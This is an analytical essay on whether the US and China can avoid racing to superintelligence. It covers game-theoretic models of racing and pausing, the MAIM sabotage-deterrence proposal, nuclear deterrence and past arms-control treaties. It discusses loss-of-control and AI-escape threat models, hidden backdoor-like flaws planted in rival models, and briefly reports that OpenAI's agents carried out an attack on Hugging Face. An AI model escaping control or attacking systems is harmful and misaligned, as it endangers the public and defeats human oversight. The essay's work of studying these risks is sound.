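| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States should still race, since 1 is better than 0. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

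With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also find a trust dilemma, but they assign payoffs of 5 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone, so the chance must be more than one in three. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, but their order determines which dilemma the states face, and their sizes determine how much trust is enough.

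The two views disagree about whether a state would want to race if it knew that its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman argue that it wouldn't, starting from assumptions that advocates of racing share. If a superintelligence could defeat any army, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But sudden improvement would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

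Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care mainly about their own security. A secure state gains little by racing against a rival that is holding back, and takes a considerable risk. But a government might still be tempted to race if it wanted to dominate the world or thought alignment was fairly easy.

They admit that fear of extinction isn't enough to stop a state from racing. In their example, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as that catastrophe, whether or not China controls the system. It therefore races, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, so the agreement's effect depends heavily on whether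 each country could check what the other was doing.

*Against racing to AGI* turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing the payoffs in three steps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would dominate. After these two steps, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. This changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mostly because of the benefits of cooperation. Someone who expected little from cooperation with China could accept the first two steps and still favour racing.

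### A condition for the prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research institute RAND, presents a model that can produce either dilemma. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one hurries, it is more likely to be first. Hurrying also harms both countries in the model, which represents risks such as war or loss of control.

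The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

(extra chance of winning from hurrying alone) × (value of coming first − value of coming second) > shared cost.

If the shared cost is greater than the gain from hurrying, the result is a trust dilemma. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and hurrying alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The gain from hurrying is 20% of the difference between first and second place, which is 80, so it equals 16. The next table gives one country's expected payoff for a shared cost below 16 and for one above it.

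| Shared cost | Both careful | Only this country hurries | Both hurry | Only the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | 14 |

In RAND's model, if the shared cost is 10, a country does better to hurry whatever its rival does. If the cost is 30, it should be careful when it expects its rival to be careful. The model is therefore compatible with *The Manhattan Trap*, which can be read as arguing that the shared cost is high. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate that cost, but they expect countries to keep hurrying until they share an understanding of the risks and have some way to coordinate.

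In this model, a country should always hurry if its rival does, because the shared risk of catastrophe is the same whether one country hurries or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second careless project made a catastrophe more likely, a country might do better to stay careful even when its rival hurries.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and each country earns something from ordinary AI until then. With a shared cost of 10, a country that hurries alone gains 6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, being careful is the better choice as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than hurrying alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard to sustain even earlier, because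 a country that hurries can sell better models sooner and may well earn more before AGI arrives.

The threat of retaliation can help, though. If each country promises to be careful until the other hurries, and AGI is probably far off, both may stay careful to avoid a long and expensive race. This works only if each can tell when the other has started to hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds risks that accumulate and finds that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

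### Leaders and citizens

These models assume each country has a single set of preferences, but the people who decide whether to race may gain more from winning than other citizens do, or care less about the risk. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 30, the country as a whole faces a trust dilemma. A leader who counted only half of that cost would put it at 15, below the threshold of 16, and would see a prisoner's dilemma.

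A leader might do this without bad intentions. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to win an election every four years, which favours policies with quick results. A new data centre creates jobs before the election, whereas a loss of control might happen long after it. Katzke and Futerman also fear that control of a superintelligence would make a coup easy. If so, an ambitious leader might want to win the race in order to seize power, and citizens should want to avoid the race for that reason.

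Leaders can also be more cautious than their citizens' interests require. Aschenbrenner mentions that China's leaders might decide that AI threatens the Communist Party and regulate it heavily. A ruler who already has nearly absolute power has little to gain from a superintelligence and a lot to lose if it disobeys. So the objection shows that a country's interests are a poor guide to what its government will do, but it doesn't show that governments will always race.

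### A model of a mutual pause

In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues published a model that puts a number on how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. It has five variables:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is the leader's advantage over its rival. It is 0 if they are equal.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the winner's superintelligence stays under control. A state that pauses has *s* = 1. A state that races has *s* = 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.
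- The winner's advantage, *W*, measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe is. It is worth −*C* to both states.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck affects the result. The smaller it is, the more reliably the state that is ahead wins.

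When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)), which is 50% if they are equal. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's advantage grows by 1 − *s*, or 0.15. With *σ* = 0.1, the racer then beats an equal rival 82% of the time.

Suppose the rivals are equal, *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and *C* is 3, so that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

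1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
2. If one state races alone, it wins 82% of the time. Its victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 on average, so racing is worth 0.82 × 0.40 = 0.33. This is less than 0.5, so neither state wants to break a mutual pause.
3. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = −0.03.
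4. A state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of a safe win. Otherwise its rival wins, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing alone is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15 × 3 = −0.19, so a state whose rival is racing should race too.

This is a trust dilemma. The same calculation gives a different result if a catastrophe is less bad or much worse:

| Cost of lost control, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
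|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Depends on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

For equal rivals, a mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least

*W* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) / (2 × (1 − *s*)) − 1,

where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. Pausing pays even against a rival that races if *C* is at least

*s* × *W* × (exp(*B*) − 1) / (2 × (1 − *s*)) − 1.

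These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage, *W* | Uncertainty, *σ* | A mutual pause is stable from *C* = | Pausing alone pays from *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Pausing is easier when the loser keeps more, because a state then has less to fear from a rival's victory. It is also easier when luck matters more, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

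A threshold of 1.6 is low if *C* stands for human extinction, since most people would presumably consider extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning a geopolitical contest is good. But *C* also depends on how a government sees defeat. When *W* is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0 and will race. Katzke and Futerman assume that the United States sees defeat this way, which is why it races in their example.

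Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

Subversion requires a capability gap, at least with these values of the other variables. If *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, subversion happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader can be careful and still win 62% of the time, while its rival takes risks because it would probably lose otherwise. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

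This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a state with a comfortable lead chooses to use it for safety. But the gap makes the weaker state harder to persuade to pause. Equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, whereas here the weaker state will join only if it estimates *C* at 3.6 or more.

### Problems with the model

The 15% risk is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked researchers about bad outcomes from advanced AI in general, not about a race between two states. Changing it has a strange effect. With equal rivals, *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the thresholds become:

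| Risk of catastrophe if the winner raced | A mutual pause is stable from *C* = | Pausing alone pays from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, but it makes pausing alone much less attractive because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed it provides. Doubling the danger therefore also doubles the racer's head start. In reality, a reckless project might be twice as dangerous without being much faster. The conclusion that pausing alone is worthwhile only above 8.9 depends heavily on this simplification.

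The model's "pause" is also closer to careful development with perfect results than to a real moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. The difficulty of controlling a superintelligence is a good reason to doubt that any amount of care could guarantee its safety.

Under a real ban, nobody would win. Suppose each state valued that outcome at 0.5, the same as the model's mutual pause. A state that broke the ban would have no competitor, so it would eventually succeed, and breaking the ban would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*. The ban would be stable only if *C* was at least 2.3, rather than 1.6. A state that disliked the status quo would need an even higher *C*.

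Governments also act on their beliefs, so the perceived harm from losing control matters more than the true harm. If the United States thought that *C* was 3 and China thought it was 1, China would race and the United States would join it, even if the true figure was 100. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising. They cite a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause; a declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that year; and the safety institutes that several governments then founded.

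But most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and much of it is about public opinion in the United States. The Trump administration's *Winning the Race* plan is more recent. *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion is better evidence for the paper's view, because it came from China and appeared after the paper. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven co-authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at the paper's assumptions, but not to distrust its algebra, which anyone can check.

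### Would the winner dominate?

All these arguments depend on how much the winner would gain. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that the winner could dominate its rivals. Iraq had none in 1991, so the Gulf War is weak evidence of how a technological lead would work against China or Russia. If the loser of the race could still destroy the winner's cities, the winner could not simply give the loser orders.

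Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He adds that a superintelligence might discover something completely new, such as a way to disable nuclear weapons from a distance.

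James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues however that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even then. A country that feared for its missiles could move them more often, build decoys or put more of them at sea. These measures don't have to work perfectly. If a country had 300 missiles and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three would survive on average, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. Few governments would risk losing several cities at those odds.

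The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each missile survives or fails independently of the others. An attack on the network that sends launch orders might disable all 300 at once. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment consider this possibility, along with better tracking and better missile defence, and conclude that AI probably won't end deterrence. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is similarly sceptical about "wonder weapons" and doubts that genius alone wins wars. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that a superintelligence might produce such a weapon. This part of the dispute is hard to settle because nobody can rule out a weapon that hasn't been thought of yet.

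Even without deterrence, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, a slightly better AI may bring only a slightly stronger army. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Turning ideas into weapons also takes factories, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. An intelligence explosion could quickly open a wide gap, but it would also make a loss of control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its superintelligence would have no advantage.

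In the model by Roussel and colleagues, these doubts lower *W*. If *W* is 0.3 instead of 1, with equal rivals and *σ* = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable at any value of *C*, and a state does better to pause alone once *C* reaches about 2. A state that trusted its nuclear deterrent would therefore have much less reason to race.

To stay out of the race, a state would also have to believe that its deterrent would survive. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence can't stop the race, because leaders in a winner-takes-all contest would consider losing sovereignty worse than mutual destruction. But this argument depends on the winner taking everything, which would not happen if deterrence held.

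An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AGI will either leave nuclear deterrence intact, in which case the winner of the race won't rule the world, or disrupt it, which will threaten international security whoever wins. An advocate of racing can accept that AGI will disrupt deterrence and reply that if the world is going to be dangerous anyway, it is better to be ahead. This reply is reasonable if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, but they object that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so.

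A state can also reduce what it would lose by coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Among other things, the United States would prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The choice of defences would matter, because a much better missile defence would weaken the rival's deterrent and give it a new reason to race, while submarines that are harder to find would protect one country's deterrent without weakening the other's.

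## Could the threat of sabotage hold a race back?

A state that expects to lose a race to superintelligence has a reason to attack the leader before it wins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this danger as a deterrent. Under its plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, in the hope that no state would think such a bid worth making. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

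Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that rivals will sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, or threaten to, and that this will slow development. The recommendation is that governments should help such a standoff last. Someone could believe the prediction and still want governments to prevent it from coming true.

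### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing the next generation of AI. A data centre that only runs consumer chatbots would not be a target, so governments would have to be able to tell it apart from one running an intelligence recursion.

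*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why a recursion would alarm even a country only a few months behind. If the recursion sped up progress enough, a short lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability.

Rivals would have reason to act against the project whether or not they expected it to stay under control. Its owner could dominate them if it kept control, and losing control would endanger all of them as well as the owner's allies. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* adds that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first, might also threaten sabotage.

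The threats would rise in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run.
3. The state openly attacks a data centre by computer, for example through its cooling or power supply.
4. It strikes data centres with missiles or drones.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would normally begin near the bottom, which gives its rival a chance to back down before anyone has died.

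Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would discuss beforehand which projects they would attack and how far they would go. Developers would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a bid for dominance, and they would accept some form of inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for "some years", until states could move to one that is easier to check.

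### MAIM and nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what made MAD reliable. The table draws mainly on their comparison.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
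| Threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a breakthrough |
| Trigger | A nuclear launch | Gradual progress in AI research |
| Warning | Missiles are easy to detect | Progress may be hidden or hard to interpret |
| Culprit | Usually obvious | Possibly unknown |
| Effect of carrying out the threat | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Risk from the technology itself | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might escape control |

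Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Their own comparison is to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which don't depend on retaliation. It also doesn't matter much whether the victim can identify the saboteur. A government that expects its project to be wrecked has a reason not to start, even if it doesn't know who would do it.

This answers the objection about identifying the culprit, but it also makes the long nuclear peace poor evidence for MAIM. Michael Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

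Attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons are a better comparison, and their record is mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but some historians who have studied Iraqi sources think the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

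### Vague red lines

AI agents already write much of the software that goes into new AI. Their share of the research could rise from 60% to 65% to 70% without any month in which recursive self-improvement clearly began. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", because each increase is too small to justify an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that they often make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from a distance. It might also have very little time to do so, because a model that writes ordinary software well may need only new instructions to start doing AI research.

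According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones. NATO has no precise rule about when it would shoot them down, but they would probably intrude on its airspace more often if Russia knew that nobody would.

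These examples show that a vague line can work when everyone can see what happens near it. A blackout or a Russian jet over Estonia is obvious at once. But an AI project might cross a vague line without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

### Hidden progress

Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these may be poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. A better algorithm might matter as much as a new data centre and leave nothing to photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Governments might also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might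 conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival has secretly begun a recursion. Suppose also that spies detect a real one 90% of the time, but wrongly report one in 5% of the years when there is none. About 73% of their alarms would then be false.

Inspections could reduce these errors, but MIRI says the argument for how states would get them is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but they need inspections to tell which projects are dangerous. They could instead threaten things they can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. That would be much more aggressive than the policy Hendrycks proposes.

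Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and respond. If that proves too optimistic, they would set an earlier threshold for responding. But even months might not be enough. OpenAI had complete access to its own records in July 2026, yet it took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its agents were responsible.

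### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Even successful sabotage can have modest effects. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Spoiling a training run might achieve less, because developers monitor their runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. One essayist had not yet seen this stop AI development, though he admits that he has seen only a few exercises.

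Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are unusually exposed to sabotage. The biggest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply of advanced chips is so fragile that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or years. A state could strengthen all these weak points, but doing so would take time and money away from its effort to win the race.

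A delay matters mainly relative to the lead. If the United States were seven months ahead and China delayed it by six months, its lead would shrink to one month. If each delayed the other by six months, the lead would stay the same, but people would have six more months to work on safety. A reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft would reduce the fear of domination, but it would also give more groups access to a dangerous system.

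The threat of delay deters a state only if it makes the project not worth attempting. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. The state should go ahead unless sabotage would push its chance of success below 10%. MIRI concludes that threatening to sabotage the project is unlikely to be enough on its own, and that states would also have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

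Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, raise the related problem that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it may as well continue and risk an attack. However, MAIM does not require states to give up AI altogether. A state that avoided a recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, and would have something to lose by provoking an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that threats could steer developers towards less dangerous methods even if nothing could make them stop.

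### Attacking a nuclear power

The higher steps of the ladder involve attacking a country that has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

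Rendall and colleagues share these doubts, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Taiwan makes such a war easier to imagine, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over the island. The most effective way to sabotage American AI might then be to cut off its supply of chips, which China could do in a war it was fighting for other reasons.

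Whether leaders would attack also depends on what they believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that might tempt a state to start a war over AGI. Discussing a later version of the paper in his newsletter, Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes that telling leaders AI will be extremely powerful could make an attack more likely, since the danger depends on their believing it. He also notes that most people would think it crazy not to tell them.

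MAIM has the same problem. Its threats are believable only if leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. If they don't, the threats carry little danger of war but also deter no one.

So far neither side seems to see the race this way. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and see no moment of defeat approaching. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. The more likely answer is that the conditions MAIM requires don't exist yet. The sabotage could instead be secret, but a threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

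In December 2025 Delaney estimated how likely they were to arise. He imagined that the United States was ahead and gave these probabilities:

- 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- 60% that, if it did, the United States would back down and not risk a world war

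Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and he set a fairly low bar of six months, which is less than China's estimated lag behind the United States. But the calculation is useful because it shows how much has to go right. Even if each step had an 80% chance, the combined chance would be only 51%.

### Fear of being too late

A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes because, as Mazarr notes, a superintelligence might be able to block any later attack. The state would therefore have reason to strike while the evidence was still weak. Its rival would know this, and might strike first to protect its project. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

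Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states might attack too early, but they blame the race itself. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack even if nobody had heard of MAIM. Russia, for example, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would be safer if they discussed their limits beforehand and started with small acts of sabotage.

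MAIM didn't create the temptation to attack a rival, but some of its measures could strengthen it. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if a rival won, and 20 if it attacked to prevent that. It should attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of winning otherwise. Moving data centres away from cities might reduce the harm from attacking to 5 units, and the state should then attack when the chance is above 5%. Each attack would do less harm, but states would attack on much weaker evidence. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often small attacks lead to large ones, and there is no precedent from which to estimate that.

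In 2026 Mazarr proposed a different approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would monitor the other, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure hard to destroy by hiding, scattering and defending it. This is close to Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy.

Resilient Equilibrium and MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks wants them to stay exposed so that no state can safely bid for dominance, while Mazarr wants them protected so that no state is tempted to attack. They disagree mostly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single step would give one country absolute power. In that case, no step would be worth starting a war over. But if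 he is wrong, the losing country would have promised not to interfere and would have no easy way to stop a rival whose project was well hidden and defended.

### What it would do for control

Sabotage can delay a dangerous system but can't make it safe. The threat of sabotage would help with control most directly by deterring a recursion, in which AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight. If the threat persuaded developers to keep people involved, it would make a loss of control less likely even without slowing the race much. It would offer less protection against a superintelligence that developers reached by gradual steps, none of which alarmed a foreign government.

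Delaney suggests comparing the futures that MAIM and an unchecked American race might lead to. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of success after a long joint slowdown and a 50% chance after a race. An American might value a future dominated by the United States at 1, one shared with China at 0.7, and a nuclear war or a failure of alignment at 0. A peaceful slowdown would be worth 0.56 and a race 0.5, so MAIM would be the better choice only if its risk of nuclear war were below about 11%. Someone who valued the two successful futures equally would accept a risk of up to 37.5%. But if the extra time hardly improved the chance of alignment, even a small risk of war would be too much.

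The threat of sabotage could also make developers less careful. A government that expected an attack might move its project underground or spread it over many sites, and tell as few people as possible. Outsiders would then find it harder to notice if the AI escaped. The government would also have reason to hurry through the most dangerous stage of development, because its rivals could stop the project only until there was a superintelligence to defend it.

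The sabotage itself might make a system less safe. Delaney notes that China could insert hidden flaws into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unable to trust the model for military work. This might keep a dangerous system out of the armed forces, but it would also make misalignment harder to diagnose. If a model behaved strangely, its developers would have to work out whether an enemy had tampered with it or it had developed aims of its own, and each problem would need a different remedy.

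MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable to sabotage, which also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney suggests that someone who wants rivals to be able to watch and sabotage AI projects should not want laboratories to reach the highest of the five security levels, which would keep out even the best government hackers. A laboratory one level lower could still stop most criminals and terrorists, but a hostile government might be able to steal the model it had come to inspect. According to AI Frontiers, spying to check on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up with it.

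MIRI would keep the threat but use it much earlier, against the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip factories and data centres are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and an attack on them would come long before there was a superintelligence to resist it. This approach would also delay some other benefits of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. In his version, states would use the threat to enforce rules they had already agreed on. Hendrycks and Khoja also see sabotage as a step towards such rules, because they doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without being able to detect and stop cheating.

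## Could states agree not to race, and could they check compliance?

Hostile states have signed arms control treaties, and some worked. A treaty on superintelligence would have to restrict chips, data centres and training runs, which are easier to monitor than ideas but have many uses besides weapons. By the end of November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither had agreed in writing to limit AI development.

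### Earlier treaties

In June 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, the authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards.

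Either order required one side to take a large risk. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its project while the Americans still had bombs. If disarmament came first, the Americans would have given up their bombs without being able to check what the Soviet Union was building. The plan failed, and a treaty on superintelligence could fail for the same reason. The leading country would fear losing its lead, and the country behind would fear having to stay there.

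The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, dealt with this inequality through a bargain. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire any in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that non-nuclear members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors have a definite quantity to look for.

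Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had gaps. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. But almost every country has joined, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep superintelligence from everyone else before they could agree to restrain themselves.

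The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Diplomats later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stricter checks. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while each other's inspectors watched. For 13 years, inspectors from each country lived beside a missile factory in the other. The Americans could examine large containers leaving the Soviet factory, because a permitted missile looked much like a banned one.

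The INF Treaty was easier to verify because it banned these missiles completely, so any that inspectors found was a violation. Under a limit of 500 missiles, inspectors who found one would have had to find the others to tell whether the limit had been exceeded. The treaty also covered missiles with conventional warheads, so inspectors didn't need to find out which ones were nuclear. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

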